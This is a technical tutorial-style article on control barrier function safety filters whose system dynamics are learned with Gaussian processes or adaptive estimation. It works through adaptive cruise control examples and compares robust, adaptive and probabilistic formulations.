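# Control barrier function safety filters that adapt as the system dynamics are learned

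## Barrier functions, safety filters and Gaussian process models

A control barrier function safety filter is a program that runs between a controller and a physical system. At every instant the controller proposes an action. The filter passes the action on if it would keep the system inside a chosen set of safe states, and otherwise substitutes the nearest action that would. Engineers have used such filters for adaptive cruise control, two-legged walking and quadrotor flight (Mestres, Mousavi et al., 2025, *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*).

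The controller behind the filter can be a human driver or a well-understood feedback law, but the hard case is a controller that is still learning. In reinforcement learning, an agent repeatedly observes the state of its environment, takes an action and receives a reward. It adjusts its policy (the rule that turns states into actions) to collect more reward over the long run. Because it learns by trying actions, some of them will be unsafe. In *End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Continuous Control Tasks*, Cheng, Orosz and colleagues (2019) give this as the reason why reinforcement learning had succeeded mostly in simulation, where a robot can fail many times without harm.

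The filter evaluates an action by predicting its effect, which requires a model of the system. The theory is simplest when the model is exact, and filters that learn the model are built by modifying this case.

### The barrier condition

Most of the theory concerns control-affine systems, whose motion depends on the action in a straight-line way:

ẋ = f(x) + g(x)u

Here x is the state (positions, speeds, angles), ẋ is its rate of change and u is the action. The function f describes how the state changes when u is zero, and g describes how strongly the action affects each part of the state. Both can be nonlinear in x.

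The designer picks a function h of the state x and calls a state safe when h(x) ≥ 0. These states form the safe set, whose boundary is where h(x) = 0. The system is safe if this set is forward invariant, meaning that a system that starts in the set never leaves it.

In the 1940s, the mathematician Mitio Nagumo showed that, for a system without a controller, the set is forward invariant exactly when ḣ, the rate of change of h, is at least zero at every boundary point, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. This result is of limited use for designing a controller because it puts no condition on states just inside the boundary. Earlier barrier methods therefore required ḣ ≥ 0 throughout the set. In *Control Barrier Functions*, an overview of the field, Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019) describe this requirement as stronger than necessary. It prevents h from ever decreasing,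 so a car with plenty of room ahead could not use any of that room.

The modern condition lets h fall, but more and more slowly as the boundary gets near. By the chain rule, ḣ splits into a part from the drift and a part from the action, which control theorists write with Lie derivatives, L_f h(x) = ∇h(x)·f(x) and L_g h(x) = ∇h(x)·g(x). The condition is

ḣ(x,u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

where α is a continuous, strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. If at every state considered some allowed action satisfies this inequality, h is a control barrier function, or CBF. Designers often take α to be multiplication by a positive constant, also written α. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) makes that choice, with the definition otherwise unchanged.

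For the linear choice, the proof that h stays non-negative takes two lines. Multiply h by e^(αt) and differentiate:

d/dt [e^(αt) h] = e^(αt) (ḣ + αh) ≥ 0

So e^(αt) h never decreases, which gives h(t) ≥ e^(−αt) h(0). If h(0) ≥ 0, then h ≥ 0 for as long as the system runs. For a general α, the result follows from Nagumo's theorem because the condition reduces to the required ḣ ≥ 0 where h = 0.

The theorem also requires that the gradient of h not vanish on the boundary of the safe set, and that the controller be Lipschitz continuous, meaning that its action changes at a bounded rate as the state changes. Outside the safe set h is negative, so the CBF condition forces ḣ to be positive and the system heads back. Ames and colleagues stress that this matters in practice, because noise and modelling errors can push a real system out of the set. Conversely, they show that if some controller can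 keep a compact (closed and bounded) safe set invariant, and the gradient condition holds, then h is a CBF on that set for some α. In principle, the CBF condition therefore excludes no such set that a controller could have protected, but the designer still has to find a suitable h and α, and a poor choice of either reduces performance.

Digital controllers act in steps, and filters for reinforcement learning often use a discrete-time form. Cheng and colleagues require

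h(next) ≥ (1 − η) h(now)

for a fixed η between 0 and 1. After n steps h is at least (1 − η)ⁿ times its starting value, so it cannot turn negative. Setting η = 0 forbids any fall in h, while η = 1 asks only that the next state be safe. For short steps of length Δt, η plays the part of αΔt. One practical difference is that h(next) may depend on the action in a complicated way even when ḣ does not. Cheng and colleagues avoid this by using only functions h that are linear in the state plus a constant.

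### A car following another

Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, develop the theory on adaptive cruise control, and a simplified version of their problem is a convenient test case. A car travels at speed v behind a lead car at speed v_L, with a gap D between them. The safety rule is the motorist's "half the speedometer": the gap in metres should be at least half the speed in kilometres per hour. One metre per second is 3.6 km/h, so the rule becomes D ≥ 1.8v, and

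h = D − 1.8v

Let the action u be the car's own acceleration, and let the lead car hold a steady speed. The gap changes at the rate v_L − v and the speed at the rate u, so

ḣ = (v_L − v) − 1.8u

Suppose the car is doing 20 m/s, the lead car 14 m/s, and the gap is 40 m. Then h = 40 − 36 = 4, so the car is inside the safe set with 4 m to spare, and ḣ = −6 − 1.8u. With α(h) = h the barrier condition is −6 − 1.8u ≥ −4, which gives

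u ≤ −1.11 m/s²

The car must brake gently, although it is still safe. The limit on u depends strongly on α. With α(h) = 2h, the limit becomes u ≤ +1.11 m/s², so the car may speed up for the moment. With α(h) = 0.5h, it has to brake at 2.22 m/s² or more, and the old condition ḣ ≥ 0 would require at least 3.33 m/s². With a larger α, the filter intervenes closer to the boundary and leaves more of the braking for later.

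If the driver or cruise controller keeps asking for more speed, the filter holds the car at the limit, and h decays as 4e^(−t), with t in seconds. Solving the equations for α(h) = h shows that braking rises to about 1.67 m/s² after 0.9 seconds and then eases, while the speed approaches 14 m/s and the gap approaches 25.2 m. The gap never drops below 1.8 times the speed.

The calculation assumes that the car can brake as hard as the condition requires. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 m/s, 54 m behind a lead car travelling at 10 m/s. Then h = 0, and the condition requires u ≤ −11.1 m/s², which is stronger braking than ordinary tyres can deliver. So D − 1.8v, which is a CBF when braking is unlimited, is not one for a car with real brakes. In the 2016 paper, Ames and colleagues therefore build a different h, whose safe set contains only states from which the car can keep its headway within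 the braking limit. They derive two versions, one that gives the largest such set when rolling resistance is ignored, and another that has a much simpler formula but excludes some safe states.

### The filter as a quadratic program

The barrier condition is linear in u once the state is fixed, so the safe actions at any moment form a half-space: everything on one side of a line, plane or hyperplane. The filter looks for the point of that half-space nearest to the proposed action u_prop:

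minimise ½‖u − u_prop‖² subject to L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x))

An optimisation problem with a quadratic objective and linear constraints is a quadratic program, and fast, reliable solvers exist for it. With a single constraint and no limits on the action, no solver is necessary. Define the margin of the proposed action as

m = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u_prop + α(h(x))

If m ≥ 0, the proposed action passes unchanged. If m < 0, the filter outputs

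u = u_prop − m (L_g h(x))ᵀ / ‖L_g h(x)‖²

which moves the action straight towards the half-space and stops at its edge. In the car example, let the cruise controller ask for +0.5 m/s². Then L_f h = −6, L_g h = −1.8 and m = −6 − 0.9 + 4 = −2.9. The correction is 2.9 × (−1.8)/3.24 = −1.61 m/s², and the output is −1.11 m/s², the limit found above.

Real filters usually have several linear constraints, which come from limits on brakes or motors and from additional barrier functions, such as one per obstacle. Mestres and colleagues extend the explicit formula to any number of barrier constraints by dividing the state space into regions according to which constraints are active, though the number of candidate regions grows combinatorially with the number of constraints. There may also be no action that satisfies every constraint. Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues (2026) study this conflict between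 safety constraints and actuator limits in *Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems*. For linear systems with affine safety functions, they compute in advance the region where a solution exists.

The continuous-time proof requires the inequality to hold at every instant, but in practice a computer usually solves the program at the start of each control period and holds the solution until the next. This mismatch matters less as the period gets shorter.

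A temporal-logic shield is a related safety filter for systems with discrete states and actions. Temporal logic is a formal language for describing sequences of events. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a rule that a valve, once open, must stay open for at least three seconds. The shield is computed before the agent starts, by using such a specification and a coarse finite model of the environment to solve a game against the environment. The solution identifies which actions could lead to an unavoidable violation. At each step, the shield can then either give the agent a list of safe actions or correct the agent's choice only when it is unsafe. Like the barrier filter, it aims to interfere as little as possible and does not depend on how the agent learns.

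### Relative degree

The closed form divides by ‖L_g h‖², so it fails when L_g h = 0, which is common. For example, if a fixed minimum distance of 5 m replaces the headway rule, then h = D − 5 and ḣ = v_L − v, which does not contain the acceleration. Braking affects the distance only by changing the speed, so the barrier condition does not constrain the current braking input.

Xiao and Belta (2019) use the same situation to motivate their method in *Control Barrier Functions for Systems with High Relative Degree*. The relative degree of h is the number of times one has to differentiate it with respect to time before the action appears. The headway rule has relative degree 1 because it contains the speed. The fixed-distance constraint has relative degree 2, as do most constraints on the position of a robot moved by forces.

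Their remedy is a chain of conditions. For relative degree 2, define

ψ₁ = ḣ + α₁(h)

ψ₂ = ψ̇₁ + α₂(ψ₁)

and require ψ₂ ≥ 0, an inequality in which the action does appear. The invariance argument then runs twice. Because ψ₂ ≥ 0, ψ₁ stays non-negative if it starts so, and because ψ₁ ≥ 0, h does the same. Xiao and Belta call a function that admits such a chain a high-order control barrier function. The exponential barrier functions in the overview by Ames and colleagues are the special case in which every α is linear.

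In the car example, suppose α₁ and α₂ are both multiplication by 0.2. The spare distance is h = 35 and ḣ = −6, so ψ₁ = −6 + 7 = 1. Since ḧ = −u, the final condition is −u − 1.2 + 0.2 ≥ 0, or u ≤ −1.0 m/s². The protected set is now smaller because its states must satisfy ψ₁ ≥ 0 as well as h ≥ 0. Here, ψ₁ ≥ 0 means that the closing speed may not exceed a fifth of the spare distance. If α₁ were multiplication by 0.1 instead, ψ₁ would start at −2.5 and the guarantee would not apply, even though the cars are 40 m apart.

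Other constructions avoid the chain by including the stopping distance in h. For lane keeping, Ames and colleagues define h as the room left on the side towards which the car is drifting, minus ẏ²/(2a_max), the distance the car needs to stop moving sideways at its largest permitted lateral acceleration a_max. This h contains the sideways speed ẏ, so the steering enters its first derivative, and it also respects the acceleration limit.

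High-order barriers also assume that the relative degree is the same everywhere. *A model-free approach to control barrier functions for higher-order systems* (2026) gives an example in which the coefficient of the action in the second derivative is −z₁, where z₁ is one of the states. At z₁ = 0 the action drops out again, and no choice of α₁ and α₂ makes the function a high-order barrier. If the dynamics are uncertain, the model has to be accurate for both f and its derivatives, because both appear in the second derivative of h.

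### Gaussian process regression

In practice, nobody knows f and g exactly. Engineers have a nominal model, an approximation written down before any data arrive, which may leave out friction, flexing parts or the weight of the load. The residual is the difference between the true dynamics and the nominal model. A filter can estimate it from experience, because at every recorded step, subtracting the state the nominal model predicted from the state that followed gives the residual at that point plus sensor noise. Cheng and colleagues collect their training data this way.

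Gaussian process (GP) regression is the usual tool for turning such measurements into a function. It is attractive for safety work because it returns both a mean prediction and a standard deviation at every input. The standard text, *Gaussian Processes for Machine Learning* (Rasmussen and Williams, 2006), defines a Gaussian process in its chapter *Regression* as a collection of random variables, any finite number of which have a joint Gaussian distribution. Here the random variables are the values of the unknown function at different inputs. One can picture the method as drawing many random functions and discarding those that disagree with the data. The average of the remaining functions is the prediction, and their spread is the uncertainty.

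What counts as a plausible function depends on the kernel, k(x, x′), which gives the covariance between the function's values at two inputs. A common choice is the squared exponential kernel, which for a single input is

k(x, x′) = σ_f² exp(−(x − x′)² / (2ℓ²))

The kernel's value is large for neighbouring inputs and close to zero for distant ones, so the model assumes a smooth function. The constants σ_f and ℓ are hyperparameters, which the user must fix, or fit to the data, before the model can make predictions. The length-scale ℓ is roughly how far the input has to move before the function can change much, and σ_f is the spread of the function's values before any data arrive (Murray and Onken, 2020). Practitioners usually choose the values of both that make the recorded data most probable.

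Given n measurements, put them in a vector y. Let K be the n × n matrix of kernel values between all pairs of measured inputs, c(z) the vector of kernel values between a new input z and each measured one, and σ_n² the variance of the measurement noise. Taking the prior mean to be zero, the prediction at z has mean and variance

μ(z) = c(z)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ y

σ²(z) = k(z, z) − c(z)ᵀ (K + σ_n² I)⁻¹ c(z)

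The mean is a weighted sum of the measurements. The variance is its prior value minus an amount that depends on how much data lie near z.

Suppose the residual is an extra acceleration that depends on the car's speed, with σ_f = 0.5 m/s², ℓ = 5 m/s and σ_n = 0.1 m/s², and the only measurement is 0.3 m/s² at 20 m/s. The GP then predicts 0.29 m/s² at that speed, with a standard deviation of 0.10 m/s². At 30 m/s, two length-scales away, it predicts 0.04 m/s² with a standard deviation of 0.50 m/s², almost the same as its prediction with no data.

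Cheng and colleagues bound the residual by the mean plus or minus a multiple of the standard deviation, and a multiple of 2 gives about 95% confidence. That figure applies to one input at a time and assumes that the kernel and its hyperparameters suit the real function. The variance depends on where the system took measurements, but not on the measured values y. Even measurements far from the predictions therefore don't increase the standard deviation until someone refits the hyperparameters.

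### A wrong model makes the check wrong

The barrier condition is a statement about ḣ, and ḣ contains f and g. A filter that uses a nominal model, with f̃ and g̃ in their place, checks a different inequality from the one that protects the system. Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Recursively Feasible Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, write the true condition in terms of the nominal model as

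L_f̃ h(x) + L_g̃ h(x)u + Δ(x,u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

where Δ(x,u) = (L_f h − L_f̃ h)(x) + (L_g h − L_g̃ h)(x)u collects everything the nominal model gets wrong about ḣ. However many state variables the system has, Δ is a single number at each state and action, and Castañeda and colleagues have their GP learn it directly for that reason.

The second part of Δ depends on the action, and many methods assume it is zero. For the car, this means assuming that its response to the brakes is known exactly. If the car carries a load that makes it 25% heavier than in the model, the force meant to produce −1.11 m/s² produces −0.89 m/s². The true ḣ is then −6 + 1.6 = −4.4, which violates the condition's lower bound of −4.

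An error in the drift does similar damage. Suppose the real car accelerates 0.3 m/s² more than the nominal model predicts, about what a 3% downhill slope adds, while the cruise controller keeps commanding more speed. The filter picks the acceleration that would give ḣ = −h under the nominal model. The car actually follows ḣ = −h − 1.8 × 0.3, so h approaches −0.54 instead of zero. Starting from the same 4 m of margin, the car leaves the safe set after about 2.1 seconds and settles roughly half a metre too close for its speed, even though every action passed the filter's check. Adding a GP's mean prediction to the model would remove most of this error, but the mean is itself an estimate, so a filter that relies on it has to leave room in the constraint for the remaining error.

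## Building estimated model error into the safety constraint

A filter can leave room for error by checking the worst case that its estimate allows. Let Δ(x,u) again be the nominal model's error in ḣ. Suppose a learned model predicts Δ with mean μ(x,u) and standard deviation σ(x,u), and suppose the truth lies within β standard deviations of the mean, for some multiplier β. Then

ḣ ≥ L_f̃ h(x) + L_g̃ h(x)u + μ(x,u) − βσ(x,u)

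The filter can compute everything on the right. If it picks an action for which the right-hand side is at least −α(h(x)), then the true ḣ is at least −α(h(x)) too, and the invariance proof goes through as before. The result is the tightened constraint:

L_f̃ h(x) + L_g̃ h(x)u + μ(x,u) − βσ(x,u) + α(h(x)) ≥ 0

The mean corrects the nominal model, and the error bound βσ accounts for any remaining error. Castañeda and colleagues use this form with a GP and choose β so that, under assumptions about how smooth Δ is, the bound holds at all states and actions at once with probability at least 1 − δ. Other models can replace the GP if they come with an error bound. For instance, *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) uses adaptive conformal prediction to set the bound from recent prediction errors.

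### What to learn

Many methods learn the residual as a vector, with one GP for each state variable. Jagtap, Pappas and Zamani (2020), in *Control Barrier Functions for Unknown Nonlinear Systems using Gaussian Processes*, do this for the whole drift f and assume that g is known. A vector model can predict where the system will go, and it works with any h. The drawback is that the filter must convert n separate bounds into one bound on ḣ. A safe bound assumes that every component errs in the harmful direction at once, which gives β Σᵢ |∂h/∂xᵢ| σᵢ. For ten independent errors of equal weight, the sum before scaling by β is √10, or about 3.2, times the standard deviation of their combined effect. The overall confidence also falls as n grows. Jagtap and colleagues obtain (1 − ε)ⁿ, so twelve components at 99% each give about 89%.

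A more ambitious choice is to learn all of f and g. With n state variables and m actions, that makes n(1 + m) unknown functions, or 60 for a robot with twelve states and four motors. *Probabilistic Safety Constraints for Learned High Relative Degree System Dynamics* (Khojasteh, Dhiman and colleagues, 2020) and its longer follow-up, *Control Barriers in Bayesian Learning of System Dynamics* (Dhiman, Khojasteh and colleagues, 2020), aim to do this with a manageable amount of computation. Sixty separate GPs would ignore the correlations between the functions and still require a lot of computation, because each measurement of ẋ mixes f and g and so links their training data. A common alternative multiplies one kernel by a matrix of covariances between all the outputs, which for the robot has 60 × 60 = 3,600 entries to estimate. Both papers instead split the covariance into a 12 × 12 matrix for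 the state variables and a 5 × 5 matrix of kernels for the drift and the four actions. The covariance keeps this structure when new data arrive, and the model needs about as much computation as separate GPs.

Castañeda and colleagues learn only the scalar Δ, which replaces twelve or sixty regressions with one. The GP's standard deviation then applies directly to the quantity in the constraint. But the model is specific to one h, so each additional barrier function needs its own GP, and none of these GPs can predict a trajectory for a planner. Each GP still takes the full state and action as inputs, so it still needs data across a large state space.

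The scalar approach also has an advantage at high relative degree, where a vector model would have to supply the residual's derivatives too. *Feasibility and Singularity in High-Order Safety-Critical Control for Quadrotor UAVs* (Yago Nieto and Colombo, 2026) uses a barrier to keep pairs of quadrotors apart, and the barrier must be differentiated four times before the motor torques appear. The GPs learn the error in the fourth-order condition directly, which avoids differentiating an unknown force.

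### When only the drift is uncertain

If the nominal model has the effect of the action right, Δ depends on x alone. Then μ and σ are fixed numbers once the state is known, and the tightened constraint reads

L_g̃ h(x)u ≥ −α(h(x)) − L_f̃ h(x) − μ(x) + βσ(x)

This constraint is still linear in u, so the safe actions still form a half-space and the filter is still a quadratic program. The error bound shifts the boundary of the half-space without tilting it. The closed formula still applies, with μ − βσ added to the margin m. Yago Nieto and Colombo get a quadratic program because they assume that the unknown forces depend only on position and velocity, which keeps the uncertainty out of the coefficients of the action.

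In the car example, let an unknown offset d, from a slope or a headwind, add to the acceleration. At 20 m/s, 40 m behind a lead car doing 14 m/s, ḣ = −6 − 1.8u − 1.8d. Before any data arrive, suppose the model gives d a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.25 m/s². With β = 2, d could be as large as 0.5, and the constraint becomes −6 − 1.8u − 0.9 ≥ −4, so

u ≤ −1.61 m/s²

The nominal model alone gave a limit of −1.11 m/s². Suppose that after some driving the mean is 0.3 and the standard deviation is 0.05. The largest plausible offset is now 0.4, and the limit becomes −1.51 m/s². If d is 0.3, a filter using the exact value would set the limit at −1.41 m/s², so the limit is conservative by 0.10 m/s².

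Although the standard deviation fell by four fifths, the limit moved by only 0.10 m/s². The data narrowed the range of d but also revealed a downhill slope, and the two effects mostly cancelled. If the car had been climbing, with a mean of −0.3, the same amount of data would have relaxed the limit to −0.91.

Another measure of the conservatism is how far inside the boundary the car settles. If the driver keeps asking for more speed, the tightened filter produces ḣ = −h + 1.8(μ + 2σ − d). With d = 0.3, the car settles 0.36 m inside the boundary under the first model and 0.18 m inside under the second. With the uncorrected filter, it settled 0.54 m outside.

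### When the effect of the action is uncertain too

Now let the brakes be uncertain as well, so that the car's acceleration is bu + d. The nominal model has b = 1, and the overloaded car of the earlier example has b = 0.8. Give b a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1, keep the second model of d, and treat the two errors as uncorrelated. The standard deviation of the acceleration is then

√(0.05² + 0.1² u²)

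Two standard deviations come to 0.1 m/s² with no braking and 1.0 m/s² at 5 m/s² of braking. Harder braking increases both the expected deceleration and the uncertainty about it, so the filter has to account for both. Solving the constraint gives u ≤ −1.78 m/s², compared with −1.51 when the brakes were known exactly.

The constraint is no longer linear, but it has a convenient shape. Let y = (1, u) be the action with a 1 placed in front. If the predicted mean is linear in y and the predicted variance is yᵀΣ(x)y for some matrix Σ(x), the standard deviation is the length of the vector Σ(x)^½ y. The constraint then has the form

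β ‖Σ(x)^½ y‖ ≤ (a linear function of u) + (a constant)

Inequalities of this kind, with the length of a linear expression on one side and a linear expression on the other, are second-order cone constraints, which describe convex sets. With a two-dimensional action, the half-plane of safe choices becomes a region with a curved edge. The objective can be written in the same form by minimising a new variable t subject to ‖u − u_prop‖ ≤ t. Castañeda and colleagues prove that the whole filter is a second-order cone program, which modern solvers handle fast enough for real-time use. Unlike the original filter, it may have no solution even with one constraint and no limits on the actions, because the uncertainty can grow faster with u than the benefit does.

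### The composite kernel

The cone program requires the mean to be linear in y and the variance to be quadratic in y. An ordinary kernel on (x,u) gives neither. With the squared exponential kernel, for instance, the predicted effect of braking would vary nonlinearly with u, and the set of allowed actions might not be convex.

Fitting the two parts of Δ(x,u) = Δ₁(x) + Δ₂(x)u separately is not possible either, since each measurement gives only their sum. The solution comes from Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2020), in *Gaussian Process-based Min-norm Stabilizing Controller for Control-Affine Systems*, who developed it for stabilising a system at a target. Suppose that Δ₁ and Δ₂ are independent GPs with kernels k₁ and k₂. For a single action, the covariance between Δ(x,u) and Δ(x′,u′) is then

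k_c = k₁(x,x′) + u u′ k₂(x,x′)

With m actions, the m + 1 kernels combine into the composite kernel k_c = yᵀ diag(k₁, …, k_{m+1}) y′, which the paper calls the affine dot product compound kernel. It is a valid covariance because products and sums of valid kernels are valid. Putting k_c into the usual GP formulas gives a mean m(x)ᵀy and a variance yᵀΣ(x)y, the forms that the cone program requires. According to *Pointwise Feasibility of Gaussian Process-based Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty* (2021), this structure also fits the data much better than an arbitrary kernel. *Learning High-Order Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes* (2024) extends the kernel to barriers of higher relative degree.

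The two parts are independent at first, but the data make them correlated, which gives Σ(x) off-diagonal entries. Suppose the standard deviations are initially 0.25 for d and 0.1 for b, and the car makes one measurement while braking at 1 m/s², with a noise of 0.05. At the same state, the GP's standard deviation for the acceleration is then 0.05 m/s² for the same braking action, 0.10 for no braking, and 0.29 for braking at 4 m/s². The uncertainty differs because the measurement gives a precise estimate of only one combination of d and b, and other actions depend on other combinations. Data from gentle stops alone, however many are recorded, therefore give the GP little information about an emergency stop.

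### The constraint as a probability

Khojasteh and colleagues reach a similar constraint by treating the dynamics as random. Given the data, f and g have a joint Gaussian distribution at each state, and the barrier expression

C(x,u) = L_f h(x) + L_g h(x)u + α(h(x))

is linear in them, so it is Gaussian too. The filter requires C ≥ 0 with a probability of at least p, which is called a chance constraint. For a Gaussian variable this means

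E[C] ≥ Φ⁻¹(p) √Var[C]

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. The formula matches the tightened constraint, with Φ⁻¹(p) in the role of β. The multiplier of 2 in the car example corresponds to p = 97.7%, because only errors in one direction are dangerous. At p = 50% the multiplier is zero, and the filter trusts the mean alone. The probability here refers to one state at one moment, given the GP prior, whereas Castañeda and colleagues choose β to cover all states and actions together.

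The method also accounts for the time between updates to the action. The filter can require C ≥ ζ, for a positive ζ, instead of C ≥ 0, and Khojasteh and colleagues derive how long the computer can then hold an action before C could fall below zero. This time increases with ζ and decreases as the state moves faster. The derivation relies on another probabilistic bound, on how abruptly the dynamics can change.

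At relative degree 2 or more, the Gaussian argument fails. The second derivative of h contains f multiplied by its own derivatives, and a product of Gaussian variables is not Gaussian. Khojasteh and colleagues fall back on Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often any random variable can fall far below its mean, using only the mean and the variance. The constraint becomes

E[C] ≥ √(p/(1 − p)) √Var[C]

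They derive the mean and variance in closed form for relative degree 2 and suggest random sampling for higher degrees. Because the inequality covers every possible distribution, it needs a much larger multiplier:

| Required probability p | Gaussian multiplier | Cantelli multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.28 | 3.00 |
| 95% | 1.64 | 4.36 |
| 99% | 2.33 | 9.95 |

At 99%, the model has to be more than four times as precise to allow the same actions.

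Khojasteh and colleagues tested this version on a simulated pendulum that had to stay out of the angles between 22.5° and 67.5°. The pendulum started at 75°, drifting slowly towards the forbidden zone. The only prior information given to the controller was that the system was control-affine with relative degree 2, and the proposed torques were at first random. Over 100 steps the filter rejected torques towards the zone, the pendulum stayed outside it, and the learned model came close to the true one. This is one short run with two state variables, so it shows that the method works but gives little evidence of how often it would fail. The optimisation problem in that paper was not always convex, and Dhiman and colleagues later replaced it with a second-order cone program.

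### Robust barrier functions

One way control engineers handled model error before they used GPs was with a robust CBF, which subtracts a fixed bound, chosen in advance, on the effect of the error. In the car example, the limit would stay at its first value, −1.61 m/s². Robust CBFs come in many forms, one for nearly every kind of uncertainty. Alan, Molnar and colleagues (2023), in *Parameterized Barrier Functions to Guarantee Safety under Uncertainty*, call this a "fractured landscape" and propose a single form to cover it. All robust CBFs depend on the bound. Castañeda and colleagues point out that a bound that is too small can lead to unsafe behaviour, and one that is too large can make the system useless in practice.

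Fixed bounds can also cover uncertainty in the action's effect without a cone program. If the unknown parameters lie in a box, the worst case is at a corner, and linear programming duality replaces the requirement that the constraint hold for every parameter in the box with a few extra variables and linear constraints. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Nonlinear Control Systems with Uncertainty* (Cohen, Belta and Tron, 2022) uses this method to keep the filter a quadratic program, and uses data to shrink the set of possible parameters while the system runs. The box makes the filter more restrictive because it includes the case in which both errors are at their extremes. For the car with uncertain brakes, the worst corner is d = 0.4 with b = 0.8, and the limit is −1.89 m/s² instead of −1.78.

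*Safe exploration in model-based reinforcement learning using control barrier functions* (Cohen and Belta, 2023) adds a term to the action instead of using error bounds in the controller. The term pushes the system away from the boundary of the safe set and grows without limit as the system approaches it. It uses g but not the drift f, so safety does not depend on how well f has been learned. Safety still requires actuators that can deliver very large actions, which Cohen and Belta warn may exceed physical limits.

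### Adaptive barrier functions

Adaptive CBFs adjust an estimate while the system runs. Taylor and Ames (2019), in *Adaptive Safety with Control Barrier Functions*, assume dynamics of the form

ẋ = f(x) + F(x)θ + g(x)u

where F is a known matrix of functions, the regressor, and θ is a vector of unknown constants. In their cruise-control example, the friction on the car is f₀ + f₁v + f₂v². The designer knows this shape and not the three coefficients. A GP needs no such formula.

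The filter uses the current estimate θ̂ as if it were true and requires ḣ ≥ 0. When h itself does not depend on θ, the estimate follows the update law

dθ̂/dt = −Γ (∇h(x) F(x))ᵀ

with a positive definite gain matrix Γ. The proof considers h − ½ θ̃ᵀΓ⁻¹θ̃, where θ̃ = θ − θ̂ is the estimation error. The update law exactly cancels the harm that a wrong estimate does to ḣ, so this quantity never decreases. If it starts non-negative, h stays non-negative. That start requires a known bound on the initial error and a large enough gain.

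The adaptation law does not use prediction error. For the car, with θ = d, it becomes dd̂/dt = 1.8Γ, so the estimate rises steadily whether the road slopes up or down. Adaptation makes the filter more cautious over time but does not identify the slope. Taylor and Ames note that the estimate need not converge or even stay bounded.

The condition ḣ ≥ 0 is also the old, restrictive one. It requires the car to brake at 3.33 m/s² at the start, twice the braking that the robust filter requires. The usual α term cannot simply be added back, because the quantity in the proof contains the unknown θ. Taylor and Ames show this with the system ẋ = θ + u and the safe set |x| ≤ 1, which under the relaxed condition ends up in a permanent oscillation that leaves the safe set. They fix this by making h constant except in a band near the boundary, so that the filter and the update act only there. In simulation,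 the adaptive filter kept the car safe even though its initial friction estimates were ten times too high.

Lopez, Slotine and How (2020) found in *Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* that this remedy can make the controller switch rapidly between no action and strong action at the edge of the band. Their robust adaptive CBF assumes that θ lies in a known bounded set and keeps the system within a smaller safe set, h ≥ ½ ϑᵀΓ⁻¹ϑ, where ϑ is the largest possible estimation error. This buffer allows the α term to be restored, so the system is again allowed to approach the boundary of the smaller set.

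If d lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the estimate can be wrong by up to 1 m/s². The buffer is then 0.5 m with a gain of 1 and 5 m with a gain of 0.1, which is more than the car has. A higher gain shrinks the buffer but makes the estimate change quickly, which Lopez and colleagues say is known to cause trouble in practice. With a gain of 1 and an initial estimate of 0, the first limit is −1.39 m/s², which requires less braking than the robust filter's. The estimate then rises to its cap of 0.5 in under 0.3 seconds, after which the filter brakes 0.28 m/s² harder than the robust one would in the same state.

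Lopez and colleagues therefore add set membership identification, which learns from measurements. It keeps every parameter value consistent with the data and a noise bound, and discards the rest. If two measurements put d at 0.32 and 0.27, each accurate to within 0.1, then d lies between 0.22 and 0.37, and the buffer shrinks from 50 cm to about 1 cm. The set can only shrink, so the guarantee still holds after each update. It also means that later data cannot restore the true value if the set excludes it, which may happen when the road levels out or a reading's error exceeds the noise bound.

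Later adaptive methods relax some of these assumptions. *High Order Robust Adaptive Control Barrier Functions* (2022) handles higher relative degree if the uncertainty does not appear in the derivatives of h before the action does. For the fixed-distance rule, an unknown slope meets this condition, but an unknown lead-car speed does not. Lopez and Slotine (2022), in *Unmatched Control Barrier Functions*, remove the condition by preparing a family of barrier functions, one for each possible model, and moving between them as the estimate changes. Daş, van Wijk and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adaptive Backup Control Barrier Functions*, also handle actuator limits and unknown parameters in g, and tighten the constraint with certified bounds on each parameter. *Composite Adaptive Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Critical Systems with Parametric Uncertainty* (2026) ties the estimate more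 closely to the safety margin. It proves that its filter allows every action that a robust filter allows, but tests the filter only in simulation.

The choice between these methods and a GP depends mostly on whether the designer can write down F(x). For a car of unknown mass on a steady slope, a few constants describe the error, and the parameter set can shrink after a few measurements. A formula is harder to justify for the airflow around a quadrotor near the ground, and a wrong regressor invalidates the proof. *Barrier Bayesian Linear Regression* (Brunke, Zhou and Schoellig, 2022) takes an intermediate approach and learns the scalar barrier condition online with Bayesian linear regression.

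### Learning the barrier function itself

All these filters learn how h changes but take h as given. Castañeda and colleagues explicitly assume that h is a valid CBF for the true system. If h is invalid, as D − 1.8v is for a car with limited brakes, better data about the dynamics do not fix it.

Jagtap and colleagues first learn the drift with GPs and bound the model error with a box based on the largest standard deviation anywhere in the region. A solver then searches for a barrier function that works for every model in the box. It proposes coefficients that satisfy the barrier conditions at a sample of states, looks for a state where they fail, adds that state to the sample and tries again. The search requires a finite list of actions and may never end, but any function it returns comes with a probabilistic guarantee. They demonstrate the method on a model of a jet engine.

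Other methods use GPs to model the barrier function h instead of the dynamics. *Dynamic Log-Gaussian Process Control Barrier Function for Safe Robotic Navigation* (2025) builds h from the positions and predicted velocities of obstacles, so the uncertainty is about which states are safe.

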